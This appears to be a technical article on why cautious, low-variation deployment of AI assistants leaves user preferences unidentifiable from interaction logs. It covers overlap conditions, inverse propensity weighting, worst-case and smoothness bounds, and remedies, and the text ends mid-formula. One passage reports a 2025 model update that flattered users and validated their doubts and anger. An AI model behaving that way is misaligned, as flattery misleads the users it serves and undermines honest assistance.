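# How Cautious Deployment Makes User Preferences Unidentifiable from Interaction Logs

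## What interaction logs record and when they reveal a preference

An interaction log is an operator's record of exchanges between users and a publicly available AI assistant. For each exchange, it can include what the user asked, what the assistant answered, and how the user reacted, whether with a thumbs-up, a complaint or silence. Companies study their logs to learn what users like, and some also use them in training. For example, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT went into the reward signals behind an April 2025 model update, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

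An interaction log records how users reacted to the answers they received. To improve the assistant, an operator also needs to know how users would react to answers it has not been giving. Statisticians treat inferring these unobserved reactions from the logged ones as a problem of identification. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the logged data determines it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Some facts about user preferences are not identifiable, and this happens more often when the operator deploys the assistant cautiously, with little variation in its answers.

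Suppose an assistant answers every question in two sentences, and its log holds ten million exchanges in which users approved of 80% of the replies. Some of these users might have preferred a page of detail. The approval data would look the same whether 95% or only 60% of users would approve of detailed replies, because the log contains no detailed replies. Another ten million such exchanges would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not help determine whether the approval rate for detailed replies is 95% or 60%. Users may also write that they want more detail, which is a different kind of evidence from approval data.

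### The log and the reactions missing from it

In symbols, a log of $n$ exchanges is a set of triples:

$$D=\{(x_i,a_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the context (the prompt, plus whatever the operator stores about the user and the conversation so far), $a_i$ is the answer, and $y_i$ is the reaction, say 1 for approval and 0 for anything else. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) used this form for the logs of search engines, advertising systems and news recommenders, and it suits chat assistants equally well.

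The logging policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the deployed system chose its answers. Written $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, it gives each answer a probability in each context, called the answer's propensity. For the two-sentence assistant, a brief answer has propensity 1 in every context and a detailed answer has propensity 0. An operator can store the propensity with each triple when the system answers, as Swaminathan and Joachims recommend. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct it later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which uses the log of a deployed health coach, fits a statistical model to approximate the propensities.

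Swaminathan and Joachims describe logged data as both biased and incomplete. It is biased because answers that the old system favoured make up most of the record. The incompleteness is more serious here, because a log records only the reaction to one answer and gives no score for the others. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, each example includes the correct output, so a developer can score any prediction against it.

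Statisticians describe the missing part with potential outcomes. For user $i$ and answer $a$, let $Y_i(a)$ be the reaction the user would have if given that answer. Each user then has a $Y_i(\text{brief})$ and a $Y_i(\text{detailed})$, and the effect of detail on that user is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same moment, a limit known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). Researchers can hope to recover only averages over many people. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies potential outcomes to language models by defining a potential choice for each person, prompt and pair of responses. Nearly all of these choices will never appear in any dataset.

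Language models make half of the problem easy, because an operator can rerun any model on a stored prompt and see what it would have answered. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates this task, generating the outcome, from the task of scoring it. A company could quickly generate detailed answers to all ten million old questions, but it could not generate the reactions of the people who asked them.

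### Three conditions for reading an average reaction from a log

An analyst wants to know the average reaction to answer $a$ among users in context $x$, $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]$. Three conditions are enough to identify this average from the log.

Consistency requires that the reaction in the log is the user's potential reaction to the answer they got:

$$A_i=a \;\Rightarrow\; Y_i=Y_i(a)$$

This can fail when one label covers several kinds of answer. If "detailed" includes both a well-organised page and a rambling one, then $Y(\text{detailed})$ has no single value, and an average over past detailed answers may be a poor guide to the ones a new model would write. Bulbulia warns that treatments usually vary in this way outside controlled experiments.

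No unmeasured confounding requires that, among exchanges with the same recorded context, the choice of answer is unrelated to how the user would have reacted:

$$Y(a)\perp A\mid X \quad\text{for every answer } a$$

Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, requires that every answer of interest had some chance of appearing in every context of interest:

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)>0 \quad\text{for every such } a \text{ and every } x \text{ that occurs}$$

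Put together, they give

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x,A=a]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,A=a]$$

The first equality holds because, without confounding, the users who got answer $a$ are no different on average from the other users in the same context. The second follows from consistency. The right-hand side is an ordinary average over records in the log, so it requires overlap. If answer $a$ never occurs in context $x$, there are no records to average and the right-hand side is undefined, as Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) point out in *Positivity*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the conditions are sufficient for identification but not strictly necessary, so an analyst with further assumptions or data from several environments can sometimes rely on weaker conditions.

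These conditions may fail for an assistant because of confounding, the most familiar worry in medicine. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) describes a doctor who takes account of allergies or personal preferences that never reach the records. An analyst who compares treatments from those records will attribute to the drug differences that come from the patients. Logs of language models have the same flaw wherever users pick the model themselves. In an example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose chooses a model with a concise style and then rates it more favourably. A raw comparison of ratings therefore overstates how well the concise model would be rated if everyone had to use it.

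When the system picks the answer using only the recorded context and its own random draws, the user's unrecorded tastes cannot affect the choice, so the condition holds by construction. The two-sentence assistant meets the condition because its choice never varies and so cannot depend on anything, but this lack of variation also makes it fail overlap.

Confounding returns when analysts pool different prompts, which they nearly always have to do because few people type exactly the same words. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled replies they receive, while lay users ask simpler questions. An analyst who pools the two groups may conclude that people like jargon. Comparing answers within each kind of user addresses this problem but makes overlap harder to satisfy, because each kind of user must then have had a chance of receiving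 each kind of answer. If an assistant always gives programmers detailed answers and everyone else brief ones, its log contains many of both but has no overlap within either group.

Most exchanges also have no recorded reaction $y_i$. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers sampled produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. By classifying the sentiment of the developers' next prompts, the researchers found a signal in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. The ratings that do exist are not a random sample either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that users may rate mostly the exchanges that went very well or very badly. Whether a turn gets rated is therefore a second selection step, in addition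 to the choice of answer, and it needs its own correction. The health-coaching researchers estimated each turn's chance of receiving a rating for this purpose.

Even a complete set of reactions might not show what people would want on reflection. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what an observer can learn from seeing only which options a user picks. If an option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, the user experiences a 70% success rate. This user behaves exactly like one who perceives outcomes accurately and whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so no number of observed choices can distinguish the two. Even under all three conditions, then, a log identifies a person's disposition to react, which is narrower than their considered interest.

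### Gaps made by a rule and gaps made by chance

A log may contain no detailed answers to novice users for two possible reasons. In a deterministic violation of overlap, the propensity is zero because some rule or fact prevents the answer. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, gives a medical example. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so researchers cannot learn from a registry that follows the guidelines how such patients would have fared with the drugs. In a chance violation, the propensity is above zero, but the answer happened not to appear in this sample.

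The data may look identical whether an alternative was impossible or only rare. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which all fifteen members of a group took the action under study. The sample could have come from a population in which members of this group cannot avoid the action, or from one in which each has a 1% chance of avoiding it. In the second population, a sample of fifteen would contain no exceptions about 86% of the time ($0.99^{15}\approx0.86$), so the empty cell is hardly evidence for either population. Telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data. Operators of assistants are better placed than epidemiologists to have it, since they wrote the logging policy and can look up whether the propensity was zero.

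The remedy depends on the type of violation. Zivich and colleagues call a deterministic violation a problem of identifiability, which concerns what unlimited data would show, and a chance violation a problem of estimability, which concerns what the sample in hand shows. A larger log tends to fill a gap left by chance, at least where the contexts fall into a manageable number of groups, but it never fills a gap made by a rule. When a rule made the gap, the analyst has to narrow the question to fewer users or fewer answers, accept a range of possible values, or trust a model that extrapolates from the answers that do appear. Such a model replaces the missing data with an assumption that cannot be tested with the log in the region where the data are missing. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) briefly proves the general principle that when two possible worlds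 generate the same record, collecting more of that record cannot distinguish them.

In practice the distinction is not always clear. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* reports an attempt to estimate what would happen if all New Zealanders who do not attend services began attending. Nothing forbids them from starting, but only about 2–3% take up monthly attendance in a given year. The researchers concluded that six survey waves with 62 background variables could not support the comparison without heavy extrapolation. Zivich and colleagues allow for such cases by requiring propensities to exceed some small positive number, not just zero.

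Jin and Syrgkanis separate identification from estimation. They combine a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that reruns models on stored prompts. Their theorem shows that the experiment and the simulator together identify how well each model would do, within the range of outputs that the experiment covered. On this account, a few thousand randomised exchanges can identify a model's performance even when millions of ordinary ones cannot. The large log is used only to make the estimate more precise.

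### What a choice between two answers fixes

Some interfaces show two answers to the same prompt and record which one the user picks. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that users attach a hidden reward $r(x,a)$ to each answer and choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

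Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Because $\sigma$ rises strictly, every probability matches exactly one difference in reward, a step that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves in a few lines. The analyst can therefore run the formula backwards. With $p$ for the share of users who pick $a$,

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 73% of users pick the detailed explanation of a tax form over the brief one, the detailed explanation leads by 1.

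The level of the rewards stays out of reach. Add any amount $c(x)$ to the reward of both answers, and it cancels in the subtraction:

$$\big(r(x,a)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,b)+c(x)\big)=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, or of −5 and −6. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the added constant $c$ may differ for every prompt. So a log of comparisons can show that users prefer one explanation of the tax form, and by how much, without showing whether either explanation was good. The unit in which rewards are measured is also a convention. If people differ in how consistently they choose, the model needs an extra factor for each person, and the data then determine the rewards only up to a common shift and scale.

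Comparisons are subject to the same three conditions, applied to pairs of answers instead of single answers. The model relaxes the overlap condition somewhat because differences in reward add up. If users have compared brief answers with medium ones, and medium with detailed, those comparisons determine the gap between brief and detailed even though nobody saw that pair. But a chain of comparisons must reach the answer in question. If the two-sentence assistant began to show its users pairs of two-sentence replies, it could collect any amount of data on which brief replies they prefer, but the likelihood would not depend on the reward of a detailed reply, so any value for that reward would fit the data equally well.

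Any log covers only a tiny fraction of the texts that a language model could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that rewards depend on a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and length. The analyst then needs overlap between combinations of features, not between whole texts. This requirement is much easier to meet, but still difficult when features nearly always occur together, as their experiments on reward models confirm.

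### What cautious deployment covers

Several ordinary practices reduce the variation in a log, and they do so by different routes.

The simplest approach is to show one answer per prompt, so the log contains ratings but no direct comparisons. This alone does not eliminate overlap, since the answer may be drawn at random and differ from one user to the next.

A low sampling temperature shrinks the randomness of that draw. A language model turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply:

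$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto e^{s(x,a)/\tau}$$

Suppose there are two candidate answers, and the brief one scores 2 points higher than the detailed one. At a temperature of 1, the detailed answer appears 12% of the time. At 0.2, it appears about once in 22,000 draws. Real models draw one word fragment at a time, which complicates the arithmetic, but lowering the temperature still makes the lower-scoring answer rarer. The detailed answer still has a positive propensity, so overlap formally holds, but most logs would contain hardly any examples of it.

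Developers also tend to keep a new model close to an earlier one, the reference model. They commonly do this with KL regularisation, a training penalty that grows as the new model's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's. An answer that was rare under the reference model will usually stay rare unless training rewards it strongly, so a narrow range of answers in one version tends to carry over to the next version's log.

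The strictest practice is to always give the answer that current estimates rank highest. Such a greedy system sets the propensity of every other answer to zero. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) describes a scheme that adds exploration, in which the system gives its best guess with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks among the other options at random with probability $\epsilon$. Any $\epsilon$ above zero restores overlap for the options it chooses among.

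These practices often occur together. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, observed that commercial translation systems are risk-averse and usually output only the most probable translation. They simulated this with a system that did the same and rarely changed. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the policy that collects the data also serves customers, and a firm wants them to have a good experience in the meantime. But *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds severe bias when methods that depend on randomness in the logging policy are applied to logs collected without any.

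"Cautious" can also mean careful about harm, which is a separate matter. An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent gives that answer a propensity of zero, so the operator cannot learn from its log how users would have rated it. The operator doesn't need to, because overlap is required only for answers the operator might want to give, and the operator can exclude harmful ones before asking what users prefer. Excluding them doesn't require the assistant to explain photosynthesis at the same length every time. An assistant can also be rigidly uniform and still harmful, if its one answer is bad.

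OpenAI's procedure in 2025 shows that a company can exercise one of the two kinds of caution without the other. After a candidate model had passed its safety checks, the company gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. Users therefore received different answers, all from models that had passed the same checks. However, the checks have to test for the right things. The April 2025 update passed them and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but it turned out to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started.

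## Why a log says nothing about answers never given

Off-policy evaluation uses the log of an assistant's old version to estimate how users would react to a new version before the operator deploys it. This is impossible if the new version would always give an answer that the old version never gave. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) note this in *Exploration Scavenging* and also prove that evaluation can fail just as badly even when the old version gave each answer half the time.

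### Two worlds with identical logs

The proof uses two contexts, two answers and rewards between 0 and 1. For example, suppose half of an assistant's users are novices ($x=0$) and half are programmers ($x=1$), and answers are either brief ($a=0$) or detailed ($a=1$). The logging policy sets the answer equal to the context, so novices always get brief answers and programmers always get detailed ones. The operator is considering the opposite policy, $h(x)=1-x$. The table shows users' reactions in two possible worlds, $D$ and $D'$, with 1 for approval. The reactions that appear in the log are in bold.

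| User | Brief, in $D$ | Detailed, in $D$ | Brief, in $D'$ | Detailed, in $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice ($x=0$) | **0** | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Programmer ($x=1$) | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

In both worlds, half the records show a novice disapproving of a brief answer and half show a programmer approving of a detailed one. The opposite policy would earn the entries that are not in bold. These are all 0 in $D$ and all 1 in $D'$, so

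$$V_D(h)=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0,\qquad V_{D'}(h)=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 1=1$$

The two logs have the same distribution, so any method of analysis will give the same estimate in both worlds, however large the log. The policy's values in the two worlds differ by 1, the largest gap possible with rewards between 0 and 1, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

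A third world fits this log equally well. In it, novices dislike every answer and programmers like every answer, so length makes no difference to anyone. An operator who only counted answers would see nothing wrong with the log, because brief and detailed answers each make up half of it, and detailed ones have 100% approval while brief ones have none.

When the context alone decides the answer, each context always gets the same answer, and the log does not show how users would have responded to a different one. Varying the answers across contexts does not solve this. Langford and colleagues show that an operator who rotates among several policies, on a schedule that ignores the context, can evaluate combinations of those policies.

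### Inverse propensity weighting and its bias

When the log does have overlap, the standard tool for off-policy evaluation is inverse propensity weighting. Write $q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid X=x]$ for the average reaction to answer $a$ in context $x$. The value of a new policy $\pi$ is the average reaction it would receive:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

The log has the wrong mix of answers for computing this average, because the old policy chose them. Weighting corrects the mix by counting each record more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the new policy would give that answer:

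$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

Suppose the old system gave novices brief answers 80% of the time, with 50% approval, and detailed answers 20% of the time, with 90% approval. The new policy would give 40% brief and 60% detailed answers. Each brief record gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each detailed record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. In 1,000 exchanges, the 400 approvals of brief answers count as 200 and the 180 approvals of detailed answers count as 540. The estimate is 740/1,000 = 0.74, which equals the approval rate the new policy would have, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9.

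To see why this works in general, take the expected contribution of one record. The old system gives answer $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the reaction averages $q(x,a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]=V(\pi)$$

The propensities cancel, making the estimate unbiased, only if the logging policy gives a positive propensity to every answer the new policy might give. This condition is called overlap, or full support. An operator who does not yet know which policies will need testing would have to give every answer a positive propensity. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, an operator who also has no information about rewards would minimize the worst-case error by choosing answers uniformly at random,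 but this would give many users content they are unlikely to want.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out what happens when the old system gave some of the relevant answers no chance at all. Let $U(x)$ be the set of answers with zero propensity in context $x$. These answers never occur in the log, so they drop out of the first sum above, and what remains is

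$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\notin U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

Subtracting the true value gives the bias:

$$\mathrm{bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big]$$

The estimate leaves out everything the new policy would earn from untried answers. For the opposite policy in Langford and colleagues' example, every weight is zero, so the estimate is 0 in both worlds, which is correct in $D$ but as wrong as possible in $D'$. The bias does not depend on the size of the log, $n$, so when the estimate is biased, more data only brings it closer to the same wrong value.

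Analysts often cap very large weights so that a few records don't dominate the estimate, but capping doesn't remove the bias. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) prove that the capped estimate is on average no higher than the true value if the propensities are correct and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They warn that the estimate may be far too low when the new policy favours answers that the old policy seldom gave.

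Leaving out untried answers amounts to giving them a reward of zero, and what zero means depends on how the operator codes reactions. Zero is the worst score if approval is 1 and disapproval is 0, but it is the best if a complaint is −1 and silence is 0. Under the second coding, the same formula favours policies that often give untried answers. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards from −1 to 0, in which a good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one has a true value of −0.7. The bad policy gives untried answers 60% of the time. If all of those answers would score −1, they account for −0.6 of its value. Weighting omits that part and scores both policies at −0.1, so an analyst might choose the bad one even with unlimited data. In their experiments, shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 made the policies selected by plain weighting much worse,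 although the shift did not change which answers were better.

An operator can at least measure how much of a new policy the log fails to cover. With full support, the weights average 1. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that their expected average is 1 minus the support divergence, which is the share of the new policy's answers that the old system could never have given in the same context. If the weights average 0.9 over a large log, about 10% of the new policy's answers would be ones the old system could not have given.

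### Worst-case bounds

Take a new policy of this kind. It agrees with the log on 90% of traffic, where approval averages 0.7, and it gives untried answers on the other 10%. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of such a policy into a part that the log identifies and a part that it does not:

$$V(\pi)=\underbrace{0.9\times 0.7}_{\text{identified}}+\underbrace{0.1\times m}_{\text{not identified}}=0.63+0.1\,m$$

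Here $m$ is the unknown average approval of the untried answers. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the new policy's value lies between 0.63 and 0.73. In general, the width of the interval is the share of untried answers multiplied by the range of possible rewards. A redesign that changed 40% of answers would have an interval 0.4 wide. If it changed every answer, the interval would run from 0 to 1, the same as with no log.

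These worst-case bounds are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) argued that a researcher who cannot identify a quantity exactly may still be able to bound it. In the example, a larger log would let us estimate the 0.63 more precisely, but the interval would still be 0.1 wide.

Inverse propensity weighting would give 0.63, the bottom of the interval, with no sign that the true value might be higher. Trimming, another common practice, drops the cases without overlap and would give 0.7. But as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, such methods typically change the population under study. Here, trimming would discard the only traffic on which the new policy differs from the old one.

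The bounds are enough for some decisions. An operator who requires 60% approval can accept the new policy, and one who requires 75% can reject it. But the bounds do not show whether the new policy is better than the old one. The old system's value is $0.63+0.1\,m_0$, where $m_0$ is the approval its own answers received on the disputed 10% of traffic. This value falls inside the new policy's interval for any $m_0$.

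Worst-case reasoning therefore favours the status quo. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies logs from systems that always make the same choice in the same context, and looks for the policy whose worst possible value is highest. The log determines the old policy's value exactly, while any untried choice might have the minimum value. Without further assumptions, the method returns the old policy.

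### Narrower bounds from smoothness

To narrow the bounds, an analyst has to assume some connection between the reactions in the log and the missing ones. It is not enough to assume that similar users react similarly. Manski explains that continuity makes reactions nearly equal for users who are near enough to each other, but doesn't fix how near is near enough. An analyst also needs a limit on how quickly reactions can change. Khan and colleagues use a Lipschitz condition. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average reaction to one particular answer among users with features $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between users. The condition is

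$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

The number $L$ is the most that approval can change per unit of distance. Each user type $x'$ that did receive the answer then limits what $\mu$ can be at a type $x$ that did not:

$$\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\mu(x')+L\,d(x,x')$$

The analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Khan and colleagues prove that these are the tightest possible bounds for a given $L$, so even infinite data would not narrow them.

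Suppose the operator scores users' experience from 0 to 1 and the assistant has given detailed answers only to users at 0.5 or above. At 0.5, 80% of users approve. With $L=1$, approval among users at 0.4 must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Among users at 0.1, it can range from 0.4 to 1, so the assumption narrows the range less for users further from those in the log. If the disputed 10% of traffic consists entirely of users at 0.4, the new policy's value now lies between 0.70 and 0.72 instead of between 0.63 and 0.73.

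Khan and colleagues tested the method on data from 2009, when Yahoo chose the featured article on its front page uniformly at random. From one hour of visits, they simulated a more cautious system that withheld less promising articles from users who seemed unlikely to click. They then used the cautious system's log to evaluate policies that withheld those articles from fewer people, which left 4% to 17% of cases without overlap. With $L=1$, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds. A model that extrapolated from the cautious log overestimated the policies' value. With larger $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped estimates from the full random data.

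The narrower bounds hold only if $L$ is large enough, which the log can refute but not confirm. In a second test, Khan and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a standard classification dataset. With $L=2$, the fitted model met the condition in every sample of up to 4,000 records, but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. An analyst with only the smaller samples could not have known that $L=2$ was too small. Even a value of $L$ that fits all the logged data may be too small for users outside it, a failure that Manski calls "inherently not detectable".

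Smoothness is doubtful in the logs of a cautious system because operators often draw a line between two groups of users they expect to react differently. If an assistant withholds blunt feedback from people who seem distressed, its designers presumably believe that reactions to blunt feedback change sharply with distress. An analyst who assumes a gradual change across that line contradicts the designers' reason for the rule. The designers may be wrong, but analysts cannot check this from the log, since it contains no blunt feedback to distressed users.

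Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of $L$. They suggest finding the largest value at which the decision would still hold, then judging whether the true value could plausibly be larger. In the example above, suppose the operator will adopt the new policy only if its value is at least 0.69. The lower bound is $0.63+0.1\,(0.8-0.1L)$, which is high enough if $L$ is at most 2. The operator can then ask whether approval could plausibly change faster than that. The answer also depends on how the operator measures distance. When users are described by very many features, most are far from one another, and the bounds become loose again.

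Analysts can also assume which direction outcomes move in, instead of limiting how fast they change. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) does this with data from a workshop and a large AI conference. Both venues had partly randomised which reviewers got which papers, to make it harder for reviewers to collude, but many pairings still had no chance of occurring. The paper assumes that a reviewer who matches a paper at least as well as another reviewer on every measure (stated interest, similarity to the reviewer's own publications and, at the conference, subject area) will review it at least as well. This assumption and a Lipschitz condition both narrowed the bounds significantly. The study found that giving more weight to text similarity would improve reviews, judged by the reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence.

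With a smoothness assumption, worst-case reasoning can justify some changes. In a numerical example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the old rule gave a treatment only to people in the upper part of a scale, although everyone would have benefited. Their method extended the treatment part of the way down the scale, to people whose lowest possible outcome with treatment was still better than their outcome under the old rule. This raised welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. The method never does worse than the old rule, provided the smoothness assumption is true and the log is large enough.

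The researchers also applied the method to a scoring system that advises a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. The system always gives the same score to people with the same recorded risk factors, so the data had no overlap. When the researchers gave new violent offences a low enough weight, they found that the system could safely flag fewer people as dangerous. When they gave them a high weight, the method returned the existing rule. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the system's overall recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

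### Remedies and what they let the next system try

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to choose a new policy from a log with deficient support. The most direct is to restrict the answers. The operator removes every answer with zero propensity and rescales the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{1-\sum_{a'\in U(x)}\pi(a'\mid x)}\quad\text{for } a\notin U(x)$$

If the new policy would give 50% detailed answers, 30% medium ones and 20% brief ones, but the old policy never gave detailed answers, dropping the detailed answers and rescaling the rest gives 60% medium and 40% brief. Weighting is then unbiased, but the new system can never give detailed answers, even if they are best. Strehl and colleagues impose a similar limit on systems that predict rewards and pick the highest. They allow the system to choose only among answers that the old one had some chance of giving, because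 a predictor trained on the log may have no good basis for scoring an untried answer.

A looser approach is for the operator to consider only policies whose support divergence is below some limit, such as 5%, and to check this using the average weight. A new policy may then give some untried answers, but the weighted estimate of its value can be off by at most 5% of the largest absolute reward.

The remaining option is to extrapolate, which means adding a predicted reward $\hat q(x,a)$ for each untried answer. The bias then depends on the errors in those predictions:

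$$\mathrm{bias}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\Big]$$

A conservative operator can assume that every untried answer would earn the lowest possible reward. When that reward is zero, this gives the same estimate as plain inverse propensity weighting. Or the operator can fit a regression model to the logged reactions and use its predictions for those answers. Doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a reward model, also relies entirely on the model for untried answers.

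Sachdeva and colleagues compared the remedies on simulated logs made from an image-labelling dataset and a set of credit-card records. They created gaps in the logs by setting every propensity below 1% to zero. Restricting the answers performed poorly and improved least with more data. Conservative extrapolation also stopped improving as the log grew. Regression did well until the researchers hid some of the input features from the model, and then it did much worse. Restricting the policies remained competitive throughout, and the researchers recommend it in practice.

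Their recommendation suits an operator who wants the best policy that the existing log can support. An operator who wants to find out whether users would like something different should also consider what each remedy will put in the next log. If the operator restricts the answers, the next system will give only answers that the old one tried. Its log will have the same gaps, and repeating the remedy will never fill them. If the operator restricts the policies, the next system may give untried answers and record users' reactions, but it will give only a few, and nothing in the old log marked them as promising. Conservative extrapolation allows untried answers but gives them the worst possible score, so the system will choose any tried answer with a better record instead. Of these remedies, only regression can lead the next system to choose an untried answer because it predicts that users will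 like it, and the next log will show if that prediction is wrong.

Other researchers look for variation outside the old system's choices. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains to help with new answers and with systems that never vary. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses the variation in which items people click, which exists even if a search engine always shows the same ranked list. If users click an item 20% of the time under the old ranking and would click it 48% of the time under the new one, each click's reward gets a weight of 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if the old ranking gave each relevant item some chance of a click and an item's value after the click does not depend on the rest of the list. The method can evaluate a new order of the same items, but not items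 that never appeared, because nobody could click them. It is also little help with an assistant that shows one answer at a time.

The hardest case is an answer that the old system never gave to anyone. Smoothness across users does not help, because an analyst has no group's reactions to extend to other users. Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, observe that existing methods cannot learn to choose such answers, and propose breaking each answer into features. In one of their examples, the features of a film thumbnail are its characters, title position and title size. A new thumbnail may combine only features that users have already seen in other thumbnails.

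In the simplest version, each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward. Suppose an assistant has given brief formal answers with 60% approval, brief casual ones with 70% and detailed formal ones with 65%, but has never given detailed casual ones. The predicted approval for detailed casual answers is 0.70 + 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.75. The prediction fails if the features interact, for example if users like a casual tone only in short replies. Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow for some interactions, which requires more combinations in the log. Even the simplest version requires the old system to have used every feature in every context. The assistant that answers everything in two sentences doesn't meet this condition, because its users have never received a long answer in any tone.

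## How rare alternatives multiply the data needed

Most language models vary their answers more than the assistant that answers everything in two sentences. They draw their answers one word fragment, or token, at a time, and unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens, every possible text has some chance of appearing. Overlap then holds, so users' reactions to any answer are identifiable. But logs are finite, and a small propensity can raise the number of conversations an operator needs to estimate those reactions from thousands to millions.

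### Effective sample size

Suppose an operator wants to know how users would react if the assistant always gave detailed answers, which the old system gave with probability $p$. Under inverse propensity weighting, a record contributes $1/p$ if the answer was detailed and the user approved, and 0 otherwise. If a share $q$ of users approve of detailed answers, the contribution averages $q$ and its square averages $q/p$, so the variance of the estimate is

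$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1n\Big(\frac qp-q^2\Big)$$

With 1,000 records and $q=0.8$, the typical error is about 0.09 when $p$ is 10%. When $p$ is 0.1%, it is about 0.89, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Averaging the reactions to detailed answers instead would not help much, because at that rate 1,000 records would contain only about one detailed answer.

Statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* computes it with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

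$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

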